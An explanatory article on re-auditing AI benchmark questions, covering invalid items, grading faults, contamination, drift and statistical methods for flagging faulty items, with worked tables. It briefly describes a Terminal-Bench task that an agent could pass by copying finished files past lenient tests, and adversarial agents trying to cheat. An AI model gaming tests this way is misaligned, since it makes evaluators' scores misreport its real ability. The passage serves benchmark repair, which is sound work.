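# Keeping AI benchmarks valid by re-auditing their questions as new models are released

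## What a benchmark re-audit is, and why one check at release does not last

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Under the EU AI Act, the scores help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes. Many benchmarks contain faulty questions that nobody noticed at release. A re-audit is a repeated check of a published benchmark's questions, after which its maintainers keep, correct or remove each suspect one.

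One simple benchmark is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Peter buys 20 popsicles at 25 cents each and 4 ice cream bars at 50 cents each, and the model has to work out the total cost in dollars. The answer key is 7. The question and its key together form an item. The grader, a short program, compares the last number in the model's answer with the key, and the model's score is the share of items on which the two match. Bean and colleagues found such exact matching in 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed. When the item is a computer task, the grader is usually a set of tests that check the result. When the answer is free text, the grader may be another model.

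A benchmark item is invalid if its score does not show whether the model did what the question asked. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, distinguish ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults. The popsicle problem has a grading fault, because one widely used grader rejected "$7.00" but accepted the same sum without the decimals. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong key, in which a problem opens with "You had 14 bags" and then asks for the number of bags, but the key is 2. An ambiguous question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that miss the slang and write about an actual bird score better.

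Grading faults take the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question and answer key. They also depend on the grading software. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K items as graded by one public leaderboard and found that about 30 were invalid. The grader was at fault in 93% of those, so far fewer would have been invalid with a better grader.

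Three further terms recur in this literature. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call it stagnation when scores bunch together without nearing the maximum. Faulty tests alone can cause this, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Contamination means that a model's training data included items or their solutions. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. Item drift is a change after release that alters what an item measures or whether anyone can solve it, such as a fact going out of date or a software dependency breaking.

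### How a re-audit proceeds

Auditors start by running a pool of models on the benchmark or taking stored answers from a public leaderboard. They arrange the results in a response matrix with one row per model and one column per question, marking correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Truong and colleagues had answers from between 40 and 91 models on each of the nine benchmarks they examined.

The auditors use the matrix to pick out suspect items. Vendrow and colleagues used a very simple rule, sending every item that at least one strong model got wrong to review. Statistical rules instead flag items that models with high scores on the rest of the benchmark are no more likely to get right than models with low scores. Experts then decide whether each flagged item is invalid. Truong and colleagues had licensed medical professionals read the medical items and a native speaker read the Thai ones.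 The experts reviewed the 50 most suspect items in each of nine benchmarks, and the share they confirmed as invalid, called precision at 50, was as high as 84%. Before the experts begin, a language model can read each question with its answer key and some sample answers, classify the item as valid or invalid, and give a reason, which the expert then only has to verify.

Auditing a benchmark for AI agents takes more evidence than a table of pass/fail results, because each item is a small working computer environment. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. For each task, one AI agent gathered the task files, records of earlier attempts and user complaints. A second assigned a defect type and drafted a repair, and a third ran the known-correct solution and challenged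 the draft. The agents could only propose changes, which human maintainers then accepted or refused. The maintainers had reason to be careful, because only 57% of the tasks the workflow flagged were among the final repairs, and it missed 29% of the tasks that were repaired. These figures may also overstate the workflow's accuracy, since they measure agreement with a list of repairs that it helped to write.

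Whether to repair or remove a question with a confirmed fault is a matter of judgement. Vendrow and colleagues corrected wrong answer keys but removed badly written questions, because repairing a question whose equations are missing amounts to writing a new one. Removal is quick but shrinks the benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues preferred to repair. For example, one Terminal-Bench task failed any agent that changed even a single byte of a database file. The instructions never mentioned this condition, so the repair added it to them. Some fixes that users had proposed left the underlying fault in place, for instance by only loosening the pattern that an answer had to match.

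The auditors then update the scores. If only a key or a grader has changed, they can re-score the stored answers without running any model. If the question or its environment has changed, the models have to attempt that item again. The auditors then publish the corrected set as a new numbered version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, requires every correction to create a new release and leave the old one unchanged, and it treats scores as comparable only within one release.

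Re-auditing a benchmark differs from adding new questions to it or retiring it. Some maintainers, such as LiveCodeBench's, keep adding new questions so that models are tested on problems they cannot have seen in training. This helps against contamination, but it does not fix a task that breaks after release, and the new questions can have faults of their own. Other maintainers retire the benchmark. According to Vendrow and colleagues, scores usually level off at around 90 to 95%, and researchers then blame the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to something harder. When Vendrow's team cleaned samples of fifteen such benchmarks, they found that retirement without an audit had hidden both many bad labels and real mistakes that nearly every leading model was still making on simple problems.

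### Old faults weigh more as models improve

A check at release goes out of date for three reasons: the faults it missed come to matter more, better models reveal faults that nobody could see before, and some questions that were sound at release become faulty.

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's items is invalid and that the grader marks every answer to them wrong. Suppose also that a model solves a share *a* of the sound items. It then fails all of the invalid items and a share 1 − *a* of the rest, so its failure rate is

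F = e + (1 − e)(1 − a)

and the proportion of its failures that comes from faults is e/F. Take *e* to be 5%, the figure that Truong and colleagues give for GSM8K (the annotations they took over from Vendrow and colleagues mark 88 of 997 items as invalid, which is nearer to 9%).

| Sound items solved (*a*) | Score on the benchmark | Failure rate (F) | Share of failures due to faults (e/F) |
|---|---|---|---|
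| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | about 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | about 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 5.9% | about 84% |

The benchmark is the same in every row, but the weakest model's failures mostly reflect its own limitations, while the strongest model's mostly come from faults in the benchmark. Faults account for half of all failures once the failure rate has fallen to twice *e*, which here means a score of 90%. A fault rate that was tolerable at release can therefore make the benchmark useless a few model generations later, even if no items have changed.

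Vendrow and colleagues measured the same quantity by counting models' errors before and after cleaning each sample. On average, faults accounted for 77% of the errors on SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems), 48% on GSM8K and 5% on the high-school mathematics part of MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam). The MMLU figure is low, as expected from the formula, because only 2 of the 270 questions were bad and models still made about 20 genuine errors on the rest.

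The formula fits GSM8K less well. The sample had 27 invalid items among 300, so a model that failed all of them would have made at least 27 errors. On average, models made 10.1 errors before cleaning and 5.2 after it, so the typical model lost a point on only about five of the 27. The formula would have put the share of failures due to faults at 84%, but the measured share was 48%. The assumption that invalid items always count as wrong is too strong, because a model may interpret an ambiguous question as its author did or pick the expected option by luck. Multiplying *e* by the share of invalid items that the model fails, about 0.2 for GSM8K and 0.5 for SVAMP, corrects for this. The correction lowers the estimated share of failures due to faults, but that share still approaches 100% as *a* approaches 100%, provided that models fail at least some of the invalid items.

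The assumption fails completely in two situations. One is contamination, where a model may have memorised the wrong key and so earn a point for repeating it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this among reward models, which are trained to rate other models' answers. One reward model agreed with apparently wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Either contamination or heavy tuning towards the benchmark would explain this, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which it was. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers the task of choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence, suggests a test for memorisation. A model that has memorised the old labels should lose accuracy specifically on the items whose labels the auditors correct.

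In the other situation, the grader is too lenient. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must recover lost changes from a code repository's history. The agent could read a folder containing copies of the finished files, and the tests compared only file contents, so an agent could pass by copying those files. Such faults raise scores and add nothing to F. Auditors who review only the items that models fail will miss them.

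Faulty questions that every model fails do not change the rankings, since they lower all scores by the same amount. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models and found 107 that all twelve missed. Those questions lower the highest attainable score to about 96.5% but do not affect the order. Rankings change when a fault affects some models and not others, as when a strict grader rejects correct answers that include the cents. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* argues that once the leading systems are within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels begin to determine the order. That seems right as a warning, but it does not always happen. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 125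 doubtful questions, including 60 on which the four leading models disagreed, the order of the twelve stayed the same.

### Better models expose faults that were there from the start

A weak model that misses a question probably found it too hard, but when the strongest models all miss it and agree on another answer, the answer key may be wrong. All twelve models missed 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then examined the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has checked those judgements, and Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models with overlapping training data can share a mistake, so the 65 remain unconfirmed. Much weaker models would have been unlikely to single out these questions, because their errors would have been spread over many more questions, most of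 them sound.

Graders can have similar hidden errors. Whoever writes the tests for a task has certain solutions in mind, and the tests may wrongly reject another valid one. That error doesn't affect scores until a model is good enough to find the rejected solution. In the repaired Terminal-Bench, pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the tests now accepted work that had been correct all along. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions, and the two weakest scored slightly lower on the repaired one. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and these two agents seldom solved them in either version. If they had been the only agents available, there would have been little reason to suspect the tests.

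A newer model found weak tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 even though the benchmark had been checked thoroughly. According to jonathanpgabor, each task received three hours of human review on average, and an adversarial agent tried to cheat on every one. He gave all the tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which did not exist when the benchmark was being built, and asked it to rate how well the tests covered the instructions. It gave 15 tasks a low rating. He agreed about ten, dismissed two as false alarms, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

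A re-audit can become outdated in the same way as the original check. Vendrow and colleagues had carefully revised GSM8K, but Truong and colleagues later found 16 more invalid items in it, using a larger pool of models and also counting grading faults. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) points out that nothing in the published numbers distinguishes an audit that found no problem from one that "did not look at the right thing".

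### Some items go bad after release

Drift does not depend on how good the models are. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 12 of the 28 had drifted because a software package version, web page or online service that the task relied on had changed. A check before release could not have caught these 12 faults, because they arose afterwards. The other 16 tasks had defects such as tests that conflicted with the instructions, or too little memory for a correct solution to run.

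The correct answers to factual questions also change over time. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that a considerable portion of the samples in widely used factuality benchmarks is out of date, so models lose points for giving current answers. Truong and colleagues found a less obvious example in the clinical part of MMLU, where some questions ask for the "second most common" condition of some kind, and the right answer depends on the place and year.

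Drift is easy to detect in software tasks. The AI auditors in the Terminal-Bench study often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, but every drifted task also broke its own known-correct solution, so the maintainers could detect drift by running that solution again. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on repairing failed software builds, periodically re-validates all its items for this reason and updates those whose outside components have disappeared. Factual questions have no solution to run, so somebody has to look up the answers again.

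### Publish-and-forget and continuous stewardship

Few benchmarks receive this kind of attention. Truong and colleagues call the usual practice "publish-and-forget" and argue instead for continuous stewardship, with recurring outside audits and a model pool that adds new releases every quarter. Errors also spread when benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones, as about four in ten of those Bean and colleagues reviewed do. Land and Bikel traced faulty GSM8K and MMLU-Pro items into later benchmarks, in some cases through many generated variants. These copies stay faulty after the original is fixed unless someone corrects them too.

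Benchmark developers have been slow to take this on. In Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind the GSM8K findings, calls their reaction "mixed", saying that most accept that measurement should be more reliable but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. This is probably partly because upkeep earns little credit. Jonathanpgabor says researchers tend to fix a few early problems and then leave a benchmark "to rot". He proposes social and financial rewards for maintenance, along with small new versions that only repair faults.

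A reader who maintains benchmarks for a living replied to that essay with a more principled objection, that the whole point of a benchmark is to stay the same so that people can compare results across years. Every change means somebody has to rerun old models, which is slow and expensive for agent tasks and impossible once a company has withdrawn the model. This is a good argument against changing scores often, but a much weaker one against frequent checks, since a maintainer could run the known-correct solutions every month, log each suspect item in public, and still publish corrections only once a year.

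## Statistical theory for finding faulty questions in models' answers

Frequent checks are practical only if maintainers can tell in advance which questions need reading. MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong and colleagues choose questions using the table of right and wrong answers that every evaluation already produces. Almost every benchmark reports one average score per model. The researchers work out what pattern of answers a sound question should show if that average is a good summary of a model's performance, and they send questions with a different pattern to an expert.

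### From an average score to the Rasch model

X_j is 1 when a model answers question j correctly and 0 when it does not. The model's total score, S, is the sum of X_j over all questions, and its average score is S divided by the number of questions. Truong and colleagues assume that S is a sufficient statistic for the model's ability, θ, which means that once S is known, the rest of the data give no further information about θ. Under this assumption, two models that each solve 70 of 100 questions have shown the same ability, whichever 70 they solved. They also assume local independence, which means that for a model of a given ability, success on one question does not change the probability of success on another.

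Together these assumptions fix the curve that links ability to success. Take two sets of answers with the same total that differ on only two questions. One has j right and k wrong, and the other has k right and j wrong. If p_j is the probability that a model of ability θ gets question j right, the ratio between the probabilities of the two sets is

[p_j / (1 − p_j)] × [(1 − p_k) / p_k]

This ratio cannot depend on θ, because then the choice of questions would reveal something about ability that the total does not. Taking logarithms, the log-odds of the two questions, log[p / (1 − p)], must differ by the same constant at every level of ability. Every question therefore has the same log-odds curve, shifted up or down. With the log-odds of one reference question as the scale for ability, and z_j as the shift for question j, the result is

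P(X_j = 1) = σ(θ − z_j), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

This is the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, in which z_j is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

For an audit, what matters is that this probability rises with ability on every question. Across a pool of models, the covariance of two questions is

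Cov(X_j, X_k) = Cov(σ(θ − z_j), σ(θ − z_k)) ≥ 0

The equality holds because, under local independence, the two results are related only through ability. The inequality holds because two increasing functions of the same quantity cannot have a negative covariance. A question's covariance with the total is Var(X_j) plus its covariances with the other questions, so it is positive whenever some models pass the question and others fail it. A sound question should therefore not correlate negatively with another question or with the total.

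This conclusion also holds under a weaker premise. Correlations stay non-negative whenever a single ability drives all the results and every question becomes easier as that ability grows, whatever the exact curve. The weaker premise is useful because the Rasch model also implies that every question separates strong from weak models equally sharply, and real questions do not. When Land and Bikel fitted a more flexible model to 32 groups of questions, the sharpness ranged from 3.6 to 15. Reporting an average does not commit anybody to sufficiency either, just as economists can publish a price index without believing that it contains everything about prices. The method depends instead on the assumption that one ability dominates.

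### Three statistics for ranking questions

Truong and colleagues calculate three numbers for each question. The tetrachoric correlation treats each right or wrong answer as the visible part of a continuous performance, with the model passing when its performance exceeds a threshold. The performances on two questions follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An earlier draft by Truong and colleagues sets out the calculation. The share of models that fail question j gives its threshold, τ_j = Φ⁻¹(P(X_j = 0)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The correlation is then the value of ρ that satisfies

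Φ₂(τ_j, τ_k; ρ) = P(X_j = 0, X_k = 0)

where Φ₂ is the two-variable version of Φ. In words, ρ is the correlation at which the assumed distribution reproduces the share of models that fail both questions. No formula gives it directly, so a program searches for it, and the question's score is its average ρ with all other questions. The detour through thresholds allows for differences in difficulty. The ordinary correlation between an easy question and a hard one cannot reach 1, even if the same ability drives both.

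The item-total correlation is simpler:

r_j = Cov(X_j, S) / (sd(X_j) × sd(S))

Since S includes the question itself, some auditors use the total of the other questions instead and call the result the item-rest correlation.

The scalability statistic Z adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what unrelated questions would show by chance. For M models it is

Z_j = √(M − 1) × Σ Cov(X_j, X_k) / √(Σ Var(X_j) Var(X_k))

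with both sums running over every question k other than j. A value near zero means no more association than chance would produce.

In theory, zero is the cutoff for all three statistics, but sampling error makes it inexact. With 90 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1, so a sound question with a weak positive correlation can easily come out negative. This is most likely with very easy questions. If 89 of 90 models pass and the one failure is a slip by a strong model, the correlation with the total score is negative even though nothing is wrong with the question. It is therefore safer to use the statistics to decide which questions to review first than to treat every negative value as a fault. In their tests, Truong and colleagues rank the questions and have experts start at the top.

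### A worked example

Suppose that six models, listed from strongest to weakest, answer five questions. Questions A to D are sound, and E has a wrong key.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Total without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
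| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three strongest models miss E and the three weakest get the point. The statistics for the five columns are:

| Statistic | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the total | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.78 |
| Correlation with the total of the other four | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.89 |
| Z | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −3.27 |
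| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

Question E ranks last by a wide margin on every statistic. Of its two correlations, the one with the full total is less extreme because E contributes to that total, an effect that nearly disappears in a benchmark of a thousand questions. E also makes the sound questions look worse. Question C has a correlation of 0.78 with the total of the three other sound questions, but only 0.45 once E is added to that total. It therefore helps to remove confirmed faulty questions and recalculate the statistics.

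The tetrachoric values are round because of a known weakness of that statistic. When one of the four combinations of pass and fail is empty for a pair of questions, the estimate becomes +1 or −1. For example, no model fails both A and E. Every pair in this small table has an empty combination. A larger pool of models has fewer, but they persist for questions that nearly all models pass, and software has to apply some correction for them.

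If the three strongest models all chose the true answer to E, correcting the key changes E's column to 111000 and the models' totals to 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The third and fourth models, which were tied under the wrong key, are then two points apart.

The method also needs most questions to be sound, because otherwise the sound ones would look anomalous. The earlier draft by Truong and colleagues contains a simulation of 100 models and 200 questions in which about half the questions favoured weaker models. The tetrachoric and scalability statistics did no better than chance, and only a fitted measure of each question's sharpness found the reversed questions. The draft presents this as evidence that no detector suits every kind of fault. This result probably has little bearing on real benchmarks, because a total score over such questions would mean almost nothing.

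### What a table of right and wrong answers leaves out

If a sixth question is added and all six models fail it, its column has no variance. Its covariance with every other column is then zero, its correlation is zero divided by zero, and no statistic of this kind can flag it. The 107 medical questions that all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed would drop out of the analysis for this reason, although many of them may have faulty answer keys. Questions that every model passes would also drop out, including any that models pass because the grader is too lenient.

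Before fitting their statistical model to 20,986 questions, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. Every model got most of these right, but on 27 every model's answer differed from the key, and Land and Bikel read those 27 by hand. Including a short list of unsolved questions adds little work to any statistical audit.

The table also omits which wrong answer a model chose. Agreement on one wrong option suggests an error in the answer key, while scattered answers suggest a hard question, but both appear as a column of zeros. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) keeps some of this information by recording the probability that a model gives to each option, and uses added noise to find questions worth reading. The questions it flagged included more flawed ones than a random selection did, according to expert annotations of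 MMLU, but it missed so many that the paper rules out using the method as a complete search.

Some sound questions produce the same pattern of results as questions with a wrong answer key. On a hard question with a tempting wrong option, weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger models agree on the tempting option, so accuracy falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel see this pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose wrong options are meant to mislead non-experts. Their method flagged six of the set's 165 questions. They count all six as false alarms, but only because they assumed that the experts' keys were right. Someone who knows the subject has to read a flagged question to tell whether it is sound or its key is wrong, because the models' answers are not enough to determine this.

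### Benchmarks that test several skills

A benchmark that draws on several abilities can produce negative correlations with no fault anywhere. Truong and colleagues extend their model to this case by replacing the single ability with a list of skills. Each question has a loading on each skill, which is the weight that skill has in answering it:

P(X_j = 1) = σ(λ_j · θ − z_j)

where θ is now the list of skills and λ_j the list of loadings. To a first approximation, the covariance between questions j and k has the sign of λ_jᵀ Σ λ_k, where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the skills across the model pool.

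If two skills, arithmetic and Thai, each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the expression reduces to ρ when question j needs only arithmetic and question k only Thai. In a pool where models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the other, ρ is positive and the rule holds. But ρ can be negative in a pool that mixes mathematics specialists with Thai-language models that are weak at arithmetic, and then two sound questions correlate negatively. Column E in the worked example could be a correct Thai question among four arithmetic ones, if the three models weakest at arithmetic were the ones trained on Thai. A question can also load negatively on a skill. For instance, a model that is better at following instructions may lose points on a safety benchmark that rewards refusals.

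It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) suggest in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that it may matter less for language models than for people. These models all learn mainly by predicting internet text, so one general ability may outweigh the rest. In their tests, detection worked about as well on a mixture of five unrelated MMLU subjects as on GSM8K alone. They still advise calculating the statistics separately for each topic when a benchmark mixes very different topics. This removes most of the problem but leaves fewer questions to compare each one with.

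### The test on GSM8K

Truong and colleagues tested whether the statistics pick out real faults by using a benchmark whose faults were already known. They took 997 GSM8K questions, with answers from 90 models on HELM, a public leaderboard. Labels from GSM8K-Platinum, the revised version by Vendrow and colleagues, marked 88 of these questions as invalid. For each statistic, Truong's team counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would find by reading down its ranking of the questions.

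All three statistics clearly beat two simpler rules, one based on how much the models' answers vary and the other on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. The three statistics found many faults near the top of the list and far fewer further down. Combining them showed that they missed different faulty questions. Flagging only the questions that all three picked out found faults fastest at first, but found fewer in the end than flagging every question that at least one picked out. An auditor with time for only a few dozen questions would therefore do better to require all three to agree, while one who wants a thorough clean-up would do better to check any question that at least one picks out.

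The labels make the statistics look worse than they are. Vendrow and colleagues looked for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys but not for grading faults, which account for most of the 30 or so invalid questions among the first 100. If the remaining questions are similar, the full set has about 300 invalid questions as HELM grades them. About 200 of these are unlabelled, so when a statistic correctly flags one, it counts as a false alarm.

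An expert read the flagged questions and found the 16 faults that the Platinum revision had missed. Several kinds of fault recur in GSM8K. For example, many answer keys treat a constant percentage rate as a constant amount. In one question, a $20,000 car loses value at "a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years, and the key subtracts $4,200 each year to reach $7,400. The wording suggests that the loss should compound, which gives about $9,861.

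### Expert review on nine benchmarks

For the wider test, Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and had experts review the top 50 from each, 450 in total. The experts confirmed 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) as faulty on the benchmark where the method worked best, and the same number or fewer on each of the others. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the questions from the three medical benchmarks, a specialist in mathematics assessment reviewed those from the two mathematical ones, and one of AIR-Bench's creators reviewed those from AIR-Bench.

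Many of the confirmed faults are plain errors of the kind the theory predicts, where a capable model answers correctly but is marked wrong. The answer key to an econometrics question in MMLU defines a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables". In a chemistry question, a stray line of explanation had taken the place of the first option and pushed the others down, so the key pointed to the wrong one. In ThaiExam, text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

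Other verdicts depend more on the reviewer, and a more lenient one would have confirmed fewer flags. One ThaiExam question asks what a doctor should do when an emergency call comes just as the national anthem starts, when everyone is expected to stand still. The keyed answer is to run to the patient by a route where nobody will see. The reviewer classed the question as ambiguous because taking the quickest route is at least as defensible, but the exam writers presumably meant to test that social norm. In MMLU's high-school mathematics, the reviewer rejected a question on factoring 36 − 9x² because three of the four options are algebraically equal, although the keyed answer is the only one that is fully factored.

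The percentages are also hard to compare between benchmarks. Fifty questions are a fifth of MMLU's 252-question clinical knowledge set but less than 1% of AIR-Bench's 5,693 questions, so a reviewer of the MMLU set reads much further down the ranking, where faults should be rarer. The experts also read only flagged questions, so their results do not show how many faults a random 50 would have contained. On GSM8K, where grading faults are common, even random selection would have done fairly well.

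Other auditors can repeat the calculations because the response matrices are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* lists 21,905 questions and 180 models. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest average score, so these data cannot reveal faults that only later models would expose. Detection also improved as the pool of models became larger and more varied, which further supports the quarterly additions that Truong and colleagues recommend.

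### The first pass by a language model

Truong and colleagues also tried a language model, OpenAI's o1, as a first reader of the 100 GSM8K questions. Their prompt tells the model to solve the question and compare its result with the answer key, then look for wording with more than one reasonable meaning, then check whether the grader rejected any of the sample answers unfairly. The model returns a verdict, a fault category and a reason of at most 15 words. The prompt includes nine worked examples, including one in which the grader rejected a correct "10.00" because the key was "10".

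The reported precision of 98% does not fit the other numbers. The breakdown of faults implies 30 invalid questions: 28 grading faults, one ambiguous question and one wrong key. With 30 to find, the highest possible precision below 100% is about 97%, from 30 correct flags out of 31. The 98% is more likely to be the share of all 100 questions on which the model and the human reviewer agreed.

o1 did well at spotting one mechanical fault that the prompt had described to it with examples. The test provides very little evidence about ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, since the sample had only one of each. It also used school mathematics, which o1 could solve reliably. When a model cannot answer a question itself, its judgement of the answer key is much less useful. The division of labour is still sensible for grading faults, since checking a short reason takes seconds.

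### Scalability coefficients

In March 2026 Hardy and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Truong's, proposed a statistic that does not assume normally distributed performances, only that a model that does better on one sound question should tend to do better on another. For each pair of questions, a program finds the non-decreasing function of the models' scores on question i that best predicts their scores on question j. The share of variance that this function explains is the isotonic R². The program gives it a plus or minus sign to match the direction of the association, then averages the signed values for each question over all the other questions. The reviewer first receives the questions with the lowest averages.

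Hardy and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad question ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Statistic | MMLU high-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation, averaged over pairs | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
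| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Z | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |

The new statistic performs far better than the tetrachoric correlation on high-school mathematics and about the same on the other two sets. It stays within 0.02 of the ordinary correlation on all three sets, and falls slightly behind it on the five MMLU subjects. The two are so close because a function of a score that can only be 0 or 1 has just two values, which leaves no curve to fit. For positively related questions, the isotonic R² is therefore the square of the ordinary correlation. For negatively related ones, the best non-decreasing function is a flat line, which explains none of the variance, so the definition as written gives zero, with or without a minus sign. Question E in the worked example would score 0, against 0.18 to 0.30 for the sound questions.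 It would still come last, but a question answered at random would score about the same. The method is more useful where graders give partial credit.

The labels behind these figures also depend on the statistics. For the five MMLU subjects, they come from the expert review by Truong and colleagues, who read only the 50 questions that the tetrachoric correlation had flagged, and every other question is counted as good. This scoring favors statistics that rank questions much as the tetrachoric correlation does and penalizes those that find a different kind of fault.

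Speed is a clearer advantage. On GSM8K, computing all the simpler pairwise statistics, including the isotonic one, took 22 seconds, while the tetrachoric correlation alone took 190 seconds. The new statistic also had the best average rank among several dozen alternatives when Hardy and colleagues repeated the test with random draws of 50 models and 200 questions.

### A curve that can fall

Land and Bikel took a different route in May 2026 by fitting a curve to each question:

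P(X_j = 1) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty, a is the sharpness, c is the success rate of very weak models and d that of very strong ones. The Rasch model is the special case with a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1. The method fits the curve to each question's answers twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compares the fits. With d at 0 the curve falls as ability rises, so a better fit for that version means that stronger models match the answer key less often.

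With 114 models, 95% of the 200 most suspect questions had wrong keys, excluding questions with no single best answer. GPT-5.4 judged the keys after reading strong models' arguments on both sides. The method also relies on strong models, since it flags questions where they disagree with the key, so the judge and the method probably share some mistakes. A much cruder rule, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models missed them, gave 91.5%. Most of the useful information seems to come from the best models' answers, and the curve mainly improves the order in which a reviewer sees the suspect questions.

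### Capability boundaries

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) presents BSDProbe, a method that checks each question without comparing it with the others. It ranks a few models from weakest to strongest by their overall results on the benchmark and has each one answer every question 20 times. It assumes that the share of correct answers to a sound question should not fall as the models get stronger.

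The repeated answers show where on the line models begin to succeed. Suppose that six models get 1, 2, 4, 16, 19 and 20 of their 20 attempts right. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model to 1 for the strongest, half of the total gain in correct answers is reached at 0.51, which Hu and colleagues call the boundary position. The boundary width is the part of the scale covered by the middle half of the gain, here 0.16. A third measure, the validity of the boundary signal, is high when the gain is large and well supported and the stronger models answer consistently.

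The fourth number, order consistency, is the one that flags suspect questions. BSDProbe fits the best non-decreasing sequence to the six success rates and calculates

D = 2T × Σ KL(observed rate ‖ fitted rate)

where T is the number of attempts per model and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the observed rate is from the fitted one. It then estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a D if success really never fell along the line, taking the least favourable case. If the answer is 5% or less, the question goes to review. Hu and colleagues ran this with two families of Qwen models and with a mixed group, six models each time.

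| Benchmark | Flagged with Qwen3 | Flagged with Qwen2.5 | Flagged with the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| PopQA | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |

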